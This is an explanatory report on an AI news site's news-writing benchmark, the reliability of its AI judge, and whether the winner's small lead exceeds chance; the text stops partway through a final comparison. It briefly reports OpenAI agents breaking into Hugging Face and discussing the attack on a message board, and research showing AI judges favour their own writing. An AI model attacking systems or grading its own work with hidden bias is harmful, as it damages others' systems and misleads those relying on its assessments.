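# GLM 5.3 Flash's first place on the Editorial Craft benchmark

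## What was reported, and who ran the test?

RuntimeWire, a technology news site written largely by AI software, compares AI models on a set of twelve news-writing and editing tasks called Editorial Craft. On 27 August 2026 it reported that GLM 5.3 Flash had come first of six models, with a mean score of 0.942 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the model the day before. RuntimeWire estimated that the model cost $0.0002 a task to run.

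| Place | Model | Maker | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 0.942 |
| 2 | Step 3.7 Flash | StepFun | 0.917 |
| 3 | Qwen3.8 Flash | Alibaba | 0.900 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5 (Fast) | Anthropic | 0.875 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 0.867 |
| 6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | 0.717 |

First and fifth place are 0.075 apart. The DeepSeek model is the only one far behind, trailing fifth place by twice that much.

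### Models, tokens and judges

All six entrants are language models, programs that produce text by continuing it. A developer trains such a program on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions, such as a request for a headline. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a page of test results and prices from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, equates 400,000 tokens with some 600 A4 pages. Developers charge by the token, usually more for those the model writes than for those it reads. A task that asks for a few sentences can therefore cost far less than a cent.

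A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a tester gives to several models to compare their scores. *AI Model Benchmark Comparison*, Dartmouth's guide to choosing a model, calls benchmarks the standard way of judging performance in science and industry, and names a few groups that collect the results into leaderboards. RuntimeWire is a news site with its own test and is not one of those groups.

A short program can check benchmark tasks that have a single correct answer, but the opening of a news story has no single correct version, and paying editors to grade every attempt would be slow and expensive. Testers often use a judge model instead, which is an AI model that grades other models' answers against written criteria. RuntimeWire's judge is gpt-5.4, made by OpenAI, which had no model among the six entrants. GLM 5.3 Flash's score of 0.942 is an average of twelve grades, not the share of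 answers it got right, and where a task asks for prose, the grade is the judge model's assessment.

### Six entrants, most of them cheap

Four of the six makers are Chinese. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Shanghai-based StepFun are AI developers, and Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud computing group that develops the Qwen models. The other two, Anthropic and Google, are American.

Five of the entrants have "Flash" in their names, a word with no technical definition. Google used it early on for its quick, inexpensive Gemini models, and other companies now use it similarly. Artificial Analysis calls the winning model a "smaller and cheaper sibling to GLM-5.3" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *GLM-5.3-Flash scores 57 on the intelligence index ...* (2026). The larger model was less than two weeks old, since SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026)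 dates its release to 14 August.

GLM 5.3 Flash had been in public use as Ox Alpha for about a week before Z.ai put its name to it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026), OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, had offered a free version without disclosing who made it, and users soon guessed that it came from Z.ai. The ranking came one day after the release, but the benchmark's twelve short tasks do not take long to run.

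Claude Opus 5 (Fast) came fourth, behind three inexpensive Chinese models, which is probably the most eye-catching result in the table. It is also the only comparison there between a cheap model and a large one. Opus is Anthropic's line of large models, and "Fast" means it delivers answers more quickly, not that the model is smaller. RuntimeWire did not test the full-sized GLM-5.3 or any OpenAI model in this run, so GLM-5.3-Flash ranked first among only six models. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, ranks it in a class of 173. The winning Editorial Craft score, 0.942, is lower than the top score in an earlier run of the test.

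### A newsroom with one person in it

Ryan Merket, an entrepreneur and technology investor based in Austin, Texas, launched RuntimeWire in May 2026. He has spent two decades in startups, and before that he built and ran his college's first online newspaper, according to *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026). The article, a feature for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, covers outlets that have built their whole workflow around AI agents, models that carry out a chain of steps with little supervision. One database lists about 30 such outlets worldwide.

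RuntimeWire's software monitors thousands of feeds, transcribes recordings and summarises long documents. It then researches, drafts, edits and fact-checks stories. Merket is the founder, the editor-in-chief and, as far as outside accounts show, the only human on the staff. However, Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* reported in August that the site was advertising for a contract writer comfortable with AI assistance. Every story carries Merket's byline because, he told Kahn, he is responsible for all of them.

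It is less clear how much of the work Merket does himself. According to RuntimeWire's ethics page, which Gizmodo quotes, the pipeline starts and ends with people, and Merket told journalists by email in the summer that a human editor makes the final call. But Salkever, in *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans*, cites RuntimeWire as stating that about half its stories begin with something Merket spots, and that over a recent month he made the final decision to publish on roughly six in ten. The other four in ten presumably went out under rules he had written earlier. Merket told Kahn in an interview that editorial responsibility starts before an article exists, with the choice of standards and of what the system may publish unattended.

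RuntimeWire has more human review before publication than Redazione Zero and less than *Journal Métro*. The publisher of Redazione Zero, an Italian site that Kahn also visited, reviews nothing before it appears. The editor-in-chief of *Journal Métro*, in Montreal, checks every draft, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary of Kahn's feature that was drafted with AI.

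All the figures for its output come from RuntimeWire or Merket. In *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, Ingram relays an email in which Merket counted 1,627 articles in the first eleven weeks, about 21 a day, with 205,000 page views in total. That averages 126 views an article, but Merket told the technology magazine WIRED that some stories get almost no readers while the successful ones draw tens of thousands. By its own count, RuntimeWire then sped up, publishing 986 stories in the 30 days to 3 October, or about 33 a day, and 5,537 in six months.

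### The Black Hat story

Most people who had heard of RuntimeWire by the time of the benchmark report knew it for one story, about an unannounced talk OpenAI gave in early August 2026 at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. The talk described how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The new detail was that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board.

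Merket was not at the talk. He told Gizmodo that he was scrolling through X when he saw a photograph, posted by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of a QR code for the talk's live captions. He captured the transcript and gave it to his system during the talk. The software compared it with official material and existing records of the incident, and Merket judged that the disclosure was news. The first version appeared about six minutes after he gave the system the text. WIRED, which had a reporter covering the conference, published more than three hours later. The magazine then wrote about being beaten, and Roush (2026) quotes that article at length in *When an AI news site breaks a story*.

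WIRED took the defeat with some gallows humour and some doubt, quoting Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, as unsure whether AI-written news sites have much of an audience. Merket responds to the more general worry about machine-made news by saying that the usual accountability applies even if the method is unusual. When a story is wrong or unfair, he told Kahn, "it is my problem to fix". He also said that the system holds a story back when the evidence is thin or when it cannot attribute a central fact. These statements describe a policy but don't show how often it fails, and Abu-Fadel points out that the Reuters Institute feature did not audit the accuracy of any outlet it covered.

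Experienced readers disagreed about the writing. Gizmodo found the 1,500-word Black Hat article "rather flat and mechanical", a blow-by-blow account without the insight or investigative depth of good human reporting. Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, thought the same article was clear, comprehensive and better than much of what human reporters produce, and said he could not have told that AI agents wrote it. Salkever, a former technology editor at *BusinessWeek* who now works for a foundation that promotes AI agents, read the site for a week and called it "high-quality slop", which he meant mostly as praise. Anyone scoring editorial craft has to decide whether Gizmodo or Ingram is closer to the truth, or at least whose taste the score will reflect.

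### Why a news site tests models

RuntimeWire has a practical reason to care which model writes best for the money. According to figures in Merket's email, it published only 2.3% of the 71,796 stories its system wrote in eleven weeks. The system wrote about 930 stories a day, or about 44 for each one published. Merket told WIRED that the site cost about $100 a day to run, which works out at roughly eleven cents per story written, not counting his own labour, which Salkever puts at 14 to 16 hours a day. A business that discards most of its drafts needs each one to be cheap, so a model that wrote a sound opening paragraph for a fiftieth of a cent would suit it well.

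The test has some credibility because the site that ran it produces news with AI every day. It knows which tasks come up, and its own articles will suffer if it relies on a bad ranking. It also isn't scoring its own product, as a developer does when it announces a new model's results. Gizmodo describes Merket as a technology investor, but none of the profiles mentions a stake in any of the six makers.

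RuntimeWire is a user, but it also benefits from having a ranking to publish, whichever model wins. Its readers are founders, engineers and investors, who would find it newsworthy that a cheap new model beat Claude. A user's test also tends to favor what that user wants. RuntimeWire wants plain, fast copy built from documents, and the editor of a magazine or a local paper might rank the same six models differently. The Black Hat scoop is good evidence that the site can turn a transcript into a story quickly, but that is a different skill from measuring small differences between writers.

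RuntimeWire knows how to make its work checkable. Later in August it reported that Anthropic was developing an unannounced meeting recorder, based on code it had found in Anthropic's desktop application. According to Salkever, it documented which versions it had examined and which of its tests had failed, and it published digital fingerprints of the files so others could confirm they had the same ones. A benchmark's tester can do something similar by releasing the tasks, the criteria and the models' answers.

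No outlet other than RuntimeWire appears to have reported the Editorial Craft result, and nobody outside RuntimeWire seems to have run the twelve tasks. 24/7 Wall St. featured the new model on the day of its release but cited a score from Artificial Analysis. The later profiles by Kahn and Abu-Fadel discuss RuntimeWire's reporting but not its benchmarks.

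## How far can one AI judge's grades of news writing be trusted?

A judge model grades by reading a prompt and continuing it. The prompt contains the task, one model's answer and a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. If the task is to write a lede, the opening of a news story, the criteria might be that the most newsworthy fact comes first and that the source material supports every claim. The judge writes a reply, often a short justification followed by a number. The tester's software extracts the number and averages it with the graded model's scores on the other tasks.

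The judge has no correct answer to look up. It generates a grade the same way it generates any other text, so the grade depends on the judge's training, the wording of the rubric and, under most settings, partly on chance. Two judges may give the same piece different grades, such as 0.9 and 0.7.

The judge in Editorial Craft grades each answer separately. In much of the research on AI judges, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one, so the findings apply only roughly here. A judge comparing two answers can favour whichever comes first. Grading one answer at a time avoids this problem, but requires the judge to keep its standard for a 0.9 the same from one answer to the next.

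Careful testers also grade blind, withholding the name of the model that wrote the answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that authorship labels could push verdicts in either direction. Blind grading doesn't hide a model's habits of phrasing and structure, however, and Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing.

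Outsiders need the rubric to check the judge's grades, because the same judge can grade differently under a different rubric. No account of Editorial Craft from outside RuntimeWire seems to reproduce the rubric or compare the judge's grades with an editor's.

### gpt-5.4 as a judge

OpenAI released gpt-5.4 in March 2026. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared it as a judge with 20 other models, using three sets of paired answers with preferences already on record. The oldest set, MT-Bench, dates from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues used it to popularise AI judging.

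| Test | What the recorded verdict reflects | Agreement with it | Cohen's kappa | gpt-5.4's rank among 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Experts' preference between two chatbot answers | 83.6% | 0.457 | 7 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 81.2% | 0.606 | 9 |
| RewardBench | Which answer the benchmark marks as better | 94.0% | 0.879 | 5 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that expected agreement. A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On that measure, gpt-5.4 is an above-average judge but not the best, as Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875 on JudgeBench.

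The MT-Bench row is the closest of the three to grading prose, and its two figures look hard to reconcile. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues blame for the gap, explains only part of it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally likely, 83.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. Ties probably account for most of the rest, because the percentage leaves out every pair that the human experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, gpt-5.4 is much better at spotting a clear winner than at recognising that two answers are about equally good. That weakness matters for this ranking because its top two scores, 0.942 and 0.917, are close.

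The judge, gpt-5.4, is fairly consistent. When Norman and colleagues repeated their comparisons, it scored 0.93 for agreement with itself, where 1 is perfect. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict in about 11% of MT-Bench pairs, and its bias towards one position was the fourth largest of the 21 judges, but grading one answer at a time avoids this problem. Norman and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning, the working-out it can do before it answers, so a judge with reasoning on might do better or worse.

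An AI judge's average scores hardly change between runs when it grades many items. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, gpt-5.4 scored 10,000 results three times. The mean scores of four leading set-ups, all in the seventies, shifted by less than 0.4 points between runs. Editorial Craft averages only twelve tasks per model, so one odd grade affects the average far more.

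Changing the judge can make almost no difference when answers are either right or wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded cybersecurity answers that gpt-5.4 had graded, and the two agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. gpt-5.4 was also one of the models tested, and its score was only 0.22 percentage points higher under its own grading than under Claude's. Such close agreement would be surprising for news writing, which has no answer key.

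A judge can grade consistently and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay marking, found that AI judges gave repeatable grades but erred in directions particular to each judge. For example, one might always be too harsh and another too generous. Averaging many grades from the same judge reduces random variation but does not correct this bias.

### Preference for its own writing

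The best-known suspicion about AI judges is that they favour their own work, and recent research supports it in some settings. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model favoured its own answers, even those models whose answers the panel rated among the weakest. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This comparison is a sound design because it separates self-preference from the possibility that the judge really did write the best answer.

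*The Ed-o-meter* (Yau, 2026), a small private leaderboard, discloses that its judge, Anthropic's Fable 5, rated its own answers 9.3 out of 10 and those of the models it judged independently 8.6 to 8.7. The gap looks like bias, which Yau flags as a caveat, but Fable 5 may also have written better answers, and this cruder comparison can't separate the two explanations. Fable 5 also gave another model, Kimi K3, a higher score of 9.5.

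A judge's preference for its own work can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compared judges built on Alibaba's Qwen models and found a positive bias in nine of twelve pairings between them. It found relatively little self-preference in OpenAI's GPT-4o. *CAREBench* (2026), which measures child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of such bias among three leading judges. The medical study and *CAREBench* may both be right, since ranking eight decent answers leaves more room for taste than deciding whether a reply is acceptable.

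Any bias by the judge, gpt-5.4, towards OpenAI models cannot directly explain the order of the six models, because none of them came from OpenAI. Such bias is a more serious concern for an earlier run in which OpenAI models took four of the top six places, although xAI's Grok 4.6 led another of RuntimeWire's tests under the same judge.

An indirect form of the bias is harder to rule out. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five AI models, and asked human readers and an AI judge to rate them without knowing who wrote what. The readers saw little difference, giving the human stories 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27. The judge gave every AI story a perfect 5, and the human stories 4.90. The judge was a single open-source model, but the AI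 stories came from models by five different companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so it seems to have favored machine prose in general. A similar bias in gpt-5.4 would raise the scores of all six Editorial Craft entrants, but an entrant whose prose had more of the features it scores highly would gain more than the rest.

### Length, rubrics and bunched scores

Early studies found that AI judges favored long answers. That bias would be a serious flaw in judging news writing, where much of an editor's work is cutting. The evidence on current judges conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, and gpt-5.4's correlation was 0.0018. But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which counted how often rewriting an answer flipped the verdict, found a length bias in all five of the 2026 models it tested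 as ordinary judges. The difference in methods can explain part of the conflict, because a correlation across thousands of unaltered answers can be near zero even if lengthening a particular answer would change the verdict.

The direction of length bias also varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers that had been made longer but no better, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. GPT-4o's result is mildly reassuring at most, because it is an older model than RuntimeWire's judge. Where an Editorial Craft task sets a length limit, a word counter could check it without any judge.

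Rubrics limit the effect of a judge's own preferences less than one would hope. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations, kept the answers the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion, so a judge following the rubric should have reversed its verdict. The judge did so in only 16.8% of pairs involving Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those involving Meta's LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, so some of the failures may come from clumsy reversals. Even so, the figures suggest that the rubric often barely changes how a judge rates an answer.

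Superficial changes to a rubric can also affect scores. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased rubrics without changing their meaning. Scores tended to change more with methods that relied on the raw wording than with methods that first turned the rubric into a fixed scoring specification. The paper used GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The effect of rephrasing RuntimeWire's criteria on gpt-5.4's grades is unknown but would be easy to test.

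AI judges, mostly small ones, have scored inconsistently when grading the same answers repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini grade answers to 29 questions 50 times. About 45% of the variation in scores was noise from the judge, and the rest came from differences between questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its grading ten times and found that the uncertainty in its averages was comparable to the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking. It advises readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers. gpt-5.4 is larger, newer and probably steadier, but that advice still suits a table where five of six models score between 0.867 and 0.942.

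The judge's leniency may explain that narrow range. In the short-story study, all five AI models got a perfect mark for creativity, so those marks gave no way to rank them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found similar leniency when GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to a Polish legal examination. Although GPT-4o had the criteria and the correct analysis, its scores were uniformly higher than the examining committee's, and it failed to separate much better answers from much worse ones. The top five models in Editorial Craft may be as good as their scores suggest at short news tasks, which are not especially hard, but a lenient judge would produce the same table.

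### Judges against professional readers

The first argument for AI judges is that they cost less than human experts. RAND, an American research organisation, gives the cost and slowness of expert grading as its reason for studying automated graders. *HoWToBench* (2026), a writing benchmark, hired 36 people trained in writing and paid $10 for each set of nine grades. At that rate, the 541,000 judgments by Norman and colleagues would have cost about $600,000. Grading the 72 answers in RuntimeWire's run would cost $80, or more with experienced editors. At the list prices Norman and colleagues give, gpt-5.4 could grade all 72 for perhaps 60 cents, if each answer took about 2,000 tokens to read and 200 to assess. An AI judge can also work at any hour on the day a model is released, and it applies the same rubric to the last answer as to the first.

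On some writing tasks, AI judges agree closely with people. *RAVEL* (2026) had 36 annotators with backgrounds in writing rate AI answers to 200 instructions to fill gaps in a text, edit it, expand it or write a whole one. When comparing two answers, its AI judge preferred the same one as the annotators between 88% and 92% of the time. That judge had a detailed rubric and a reference text, which is more help than many benchmarks give.

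AI judges do best on narrow questions. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), the judge decided whether a predicted editing request would produce the same edit as the writer's actual request, and it agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 100 cases. The judge voted three times on each case. It agreed with the annotator on 95% of the cases where its votes were unanimous and on two of the four where they were split. Four cases are very few, but split votes are at least an easy way to identify cases that a person should check.

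Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared GPT-5.5's preferences between AI-written research reports with those of 50 people with advanced training in computing. The model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. The study used only ten pairs of reports, so the true figure could plausibly be from 54% to 80%. People disagree about news writing too. Gizmodo and Ingram differed so much on the Black Hat article that no grade could have matched both opinions.

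Professionals and AI judges disagree most about substance. In the Polish study, the committee and GPT-4o gave broadly similar marks for style and language, but GPT-4o missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee pointed out. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a patent attorney's scores correlated well overall with an AI judge's, at 0.72 where 1 is perfect. The correlation was only 0.10 for the strength of the patent claims, which is much of what a client pays for.

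Close agreement among AI judges can make a grade look more certain than is warranted. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three human examiners gave one Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave 1 did so because the candidate had missed the decisive section of the law. Claude identified the same omission but still gave the answer 5.5.

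A news story can read smoothly but lead with the wrong fact. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (2025) found that AI ratings of newsworthiness were usually within a point of human ones. But a reporter who used the system found it much less helpful for finer decisions. It overrated vague items that sounded technically new and underrated concrete uses with real effects. A judge with the same bias might score a lede about a model's architecture higher than one about the model's effect on somebody's job. The study used OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which are older than gpt-5.4.

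There is little evidence on how well AI judges grade finished news articles, and it is not encouraging. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) asked people to choose between pairs of science news articles and had an AI judge do the same. The judge agreed with the human majority on 11 of 20 articles, which is close to chance. The researchers don't treat this as a stable estimate because the sample was so small. More troubling, the judge's scores were at best a weak and uncertain guide to how much readers learned from an article.

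Better results are possible when journalists help write the standards. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) bases its explicit guidelines on interviews with senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they assess political news. The researchers had other experts try the guidelines and revised them until the experts applied them consistently. Agreement between experts on how to classify a source rose from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then tuned an AI judge, based on GPT-5.2, against about 230 expert-labelled examples and tested it on about 150 new ones. It identified state-controlled outlets almost perfectly and sorted sources into six types fairly well. These tasks are easier than judging whether a headline is good, but the procedure would work for headlines too.

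### What this means for the six-model order

A different judge would probably still rank the DeepSeek model last, because most of the errors described here would have to count against it to create a gap of 0.150. The order of the five models above it is less certain. GLM 5.3 Flash leads Step 3.7 Flash by 0.3 points out of a possible twelve, so a judge that graded three answers a tenth of a point differently could erase the lead. Twelve tasks may also be too few to rank the models reliably.

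Claude's fourth place needs the same caution. The three cheap models ranked above it may have written better news copy. Or gpt-5.4 may have graded them higher for a plainer style or a closer match to the rubric's wording, which a human editor would not value as much. The research on AI judges does not make either explanation clearly more likely.

Where a task demands an exact format, RuntimeWire could immediately remove some of the doubt about its grades by checking the format with a few lines of code, which would apply the same test every time. Such programs also make mistakes. Yau found that a checker had failed vegetarian recipes because the words "fish sauce" appeared in a note saying they used none. But anyone can read the code and find the error, which isn't possible with a judge's taste.

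### How to test the judge

The easiest test is to have models from two or three other makers grade the same 72 answers against the same rubric. Anthropic's and Google's models would have to skip the answers from their own companies, or RuntimeWire could choose judges from makers with no entrant, such as xAI or Mistral. If GLM 5.3 Flash still came first under every judge, a bias specific to gpt-5.4 would no longer be a good explanation for the win.

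Each judge should also grade every answer several times, with the model's name hidden and the rubric reworded at least once. Five rounds by three judges would produce about 1,080 grades, which should cost tens of dollars at most. The spread in each judge's grades for the same answer would show how much of the gap between neighbouring models comes from that judge's inconsistency. It would not reveal a bias shared by all the judges, which the three AI examiners in Thailand may have had.

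To check gpt-5.4's grades against human judgment, RuntimeWire would need editors. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025), a project on recommending news by editorial values, recruited 30 experienced editors to rate 30 articles on four criteria with a written guide. Only 27 took part, and not all of them finished, so RuntimeWire would be wise to give its editors a short list of answers. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025) matched each of 100 news articles by people with two AI versions of the same event and compared all three in pairs. RuntimeWire could similarly mix a few unlabelled ledes by working reporters in with the models' answers, to test whether gpt-5.4 can tell good copy from merely fluent copy. The editors would be most useful on the tasks where the top four models' grades differ, because those grades decide the order.

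## Is a lead of 0.025 over twelve tasks larger than chance?

GLM 5.3 Flash leads Step 3.7 Flash by an average of 0.025 per task, or 0.3 of a task over all twelve. All six published averages are consistent with a judge that grades each task in tenths. If the judge, gpt-5.4, does grade that way, then out of a possible 120 points GLM would have earned 113, Step 110, Qwen 108, Claude 105, Gemini 104 and DeepSeek 86.

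A lead of three points out of 120 may reflect a real difference in skill, or it may be due to chance and could vanish or reverse if RuntimeWire ran the test again on the same models.

### Where chance comes in

Chance affects the scores in three ways. RuntimeWire's twelve tasks are a small sample of the jobs an editor might set, and a different twelve might suit Step better. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can produce a sharp lede on one attempt and a dull one on the next. The judge is also inconsistent from one grading to the next.

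Only adding new tasks reduces the effect of chance in task selection. Asking a model for several answers to each task averages out its good and bad attempts, and grading each answer several times averages out variation in the judge's grades.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard way to combine these effects. It treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. A model's score on a question is its long-run average on that question plus a random part that changes between attempts. The random part includes the judge's inconsistency but not any lasting bias. The variance of the overall score, which measures how much it would move between tests, is the variance between questions plus the average variance between attempts, all divided by the number of questions.

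More attempts therefore help only up to a point. In Miller's example, a program marks answers right or wrong, and the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Making two attempts at each question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half. Even unlimited attempts could not cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions would remain.

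RuntimeWire presumably chose its tasks deliberately rather than at random, so Miller's larger set is partly a fiction here. The luck of the selection still matters to a reader who wants to know which model writes news better, because that question includes tasks outside the test. Someone who cared only about these twelve tasks could ignore it.

### Comparing the models task by task

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the average over an unlimited number of similar tasks. The estimate is the standard deviation of the task scores (how widely they scatter around their average) divided by the square root of the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks only halves the standard error.

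The test of a lead should use the difference between the two models' scores on each task. Suppose one of the twelve tasks is a hard correction notice on which every model loses 0.3. That task lowers both averages but doesn't change the gap between them. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each task removes this shared difficulty, whereas comparing the overall averages as if they came from separate tests leaves it in as noise. Miller points out that this improvement requires no extra data. If the two models' scores are equally scattered and have a correlation of 0.5, a moderate tendency to score low on the same tasks, the task-by-task comparison halves the variance of the estimated lead.

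Testing this requires every model's grade on each task. The ranking gives only six averages, so the calculation below relies on an assumption about how much the differences between models vary from task to task.

### A worked example

Assume that the task-by-task differences between GLM and Step have a standard deviation of 0.1, or one point on the judge's ten-point scale. Dividing 0.1 by the square root of 12 gives a standard error of 0.029, which is larger than the lead. A 95% interval is calculated so that it would contain the true gap in 95% of repeated tests. With twelve tasks, it extends 2.2 standard errors, or about 0.064, either side of the measured gap. The true gap could then plausibly lie anywhere from 0.039 in Step's favour to 0.089 in GLM's.

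The same assumption gives the number of tasks a fair test would need. Testers commonly ask for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. In Miller's formula, the number of tasks is then 7.85 times the square of the standard deviation, divided by the square of the gap. A true gap of 0.025 would require about 126 tasks.

| Assumed standard deviation of the differences | Standard error over 12 tasks | 95% interval for GLM's lead | Tasks needed to detect a true gap of 0.025 |
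|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.014 | −0.007 to 0.057 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | −0.039 to 0.089 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 0.058 | −0.102 to 0.152 | 503 |

All three intervals include zero. If the judge grades in tenths, no assumption about the scatter would change that. GLM's total lead is 0.3, and the differences between tasks vary least if GLM wins three tasks by a tenth each and ties the other nine. Their standard deviation is then 0.045, and the interval still runs from slightly below zero to 0.054. Any other pattern of grades with the same total has more scatter, so a total lead of 0.3 over twelve tasks cannot pass the usual 95% test.

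If the standard deviation is 0.1, and there was no reason beforehand to prefer either model, the chance that GLM is the better of the two on tasks like these is about 80%. An editor choosing between them at the same price would reasonably choose GLM, but the evidence is too weak to report as a finding that GLM writes better.

Repeating the same twelve tasks would not settle the matter either. If half of the variance in the differences comes from the tasks and half from the models' answers and the judge, unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error only from 0.064 to 0.045, which is still larger than the lead. Adding tasks would help more. At the earlier estimate of 60 cents for 72 grades, gpt-5.4 could grade six models on 126 tasks for about $6. The main difficulty would be writing 114 more worthwhile tasks.

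These figures are small by the standards of AI testing. In Miller's example, where scores are much noisier, detecting a gap of 0.03 takes 969 questions. Miller recommends that new tests have at least 1,000.

### Why the true margin may be wider

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using methods like Miller's on small tests. Miller's intervals depend on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. With only a dozen scores, the curve may be a poor fit.

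To measure the problem, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 sets of test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. Because they had set each simulated model's true ability, they could count how often an interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true ability 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller tests did worse. The problem persisted when they compared two models on the same questions. They prefer a Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of possible abilities and narrows it as results come in.

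The simulations used answers that were either right or wrong, so the exact shortfall doesn't carry over to grades in tenths. The multiplier of 2.2 in the worked example also partly corrects for the small sample, as the large-sample figure is 1.96. But most grades on Editorial Craft must be close to the maximum, which makes these methods less reliable. A model averaging 0.942 can score far below its average on a task but only slightly above it. A very low grade that occurs once in a hundred tasks would probably not appear in a sample of twelve, and the interval would then be too narrow.

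Related tasks would cause a similar error. If one of the twelve tasks asks for a headline and another asks for a dek, the short line under the headline, from the same source document, a model that misreads the document may lose points on both, so the pair provides less information than two unrelated tasks. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

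### The same model, run twice

In August, RuntimeWire ran Gemini 3.7 Flash twice on Newsroom Reliability v0.2, its separate 50-task test, and the model scored 0.668 in one run and 0.694 in the other. That difference of 0.026 is slightly larger than GLM's lead of 0.025 over Step.

Both runs used the same tasks, so task selection can't explain the change. Gemini may have answered differently, the judge may have graded differently, or someone may have changed a setting between the runs. A changed setting would make the two runs a worse measure of chance, but it would still mean that published scores under the same model name can shift by more than the lead.

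Fifty tasks should also produce a steadier average than twelve. If the tasks in the two tests were equally noisy, the equivalent change in Editorial Craft would be about 0.053, twice the lead. That much noise corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.18 in the task-by-task differences, close to the worst row of the table. But the 50-task test is probably noisier per task, because some of its tasks require the model to decide whether to write at all, and a wrong decision could lose most of the marks. One pair of runs is also a very rough guide to the usual variation.

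Repeated scores can be steadier than this. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) gave models three attempts at each of 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a web application framework. GLM 5.3 Flash succeeded in 52 of its 63 attempts, and in 52 again on a rerun of the whole set. The exact match may be partly luck. If each attempt had an independent 83% chance of success, two totals would match about one time in eleven. The totals can also match when the model loses a success on one task and gains one on another.

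Kryukov and Petrov had each model try every task three times, so they can also report how many tasks it solved at least once. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 attempts and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. Three of its five failures were therefore on the one task it never solved, and the other two were on tasks it solved on another attempt. With one answer per task, a tester can't distinguish a model that is bad at correction notices from one that is usually good at them but wrote one bad one.

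### Winning seven tasks and losing the total

RuntimeWire also compared the full-sized GLM 5.3 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GLM had the higher total over twelve tasks, even though Kimi had the higher grade on seven of them and GLM on only one, with four ties.

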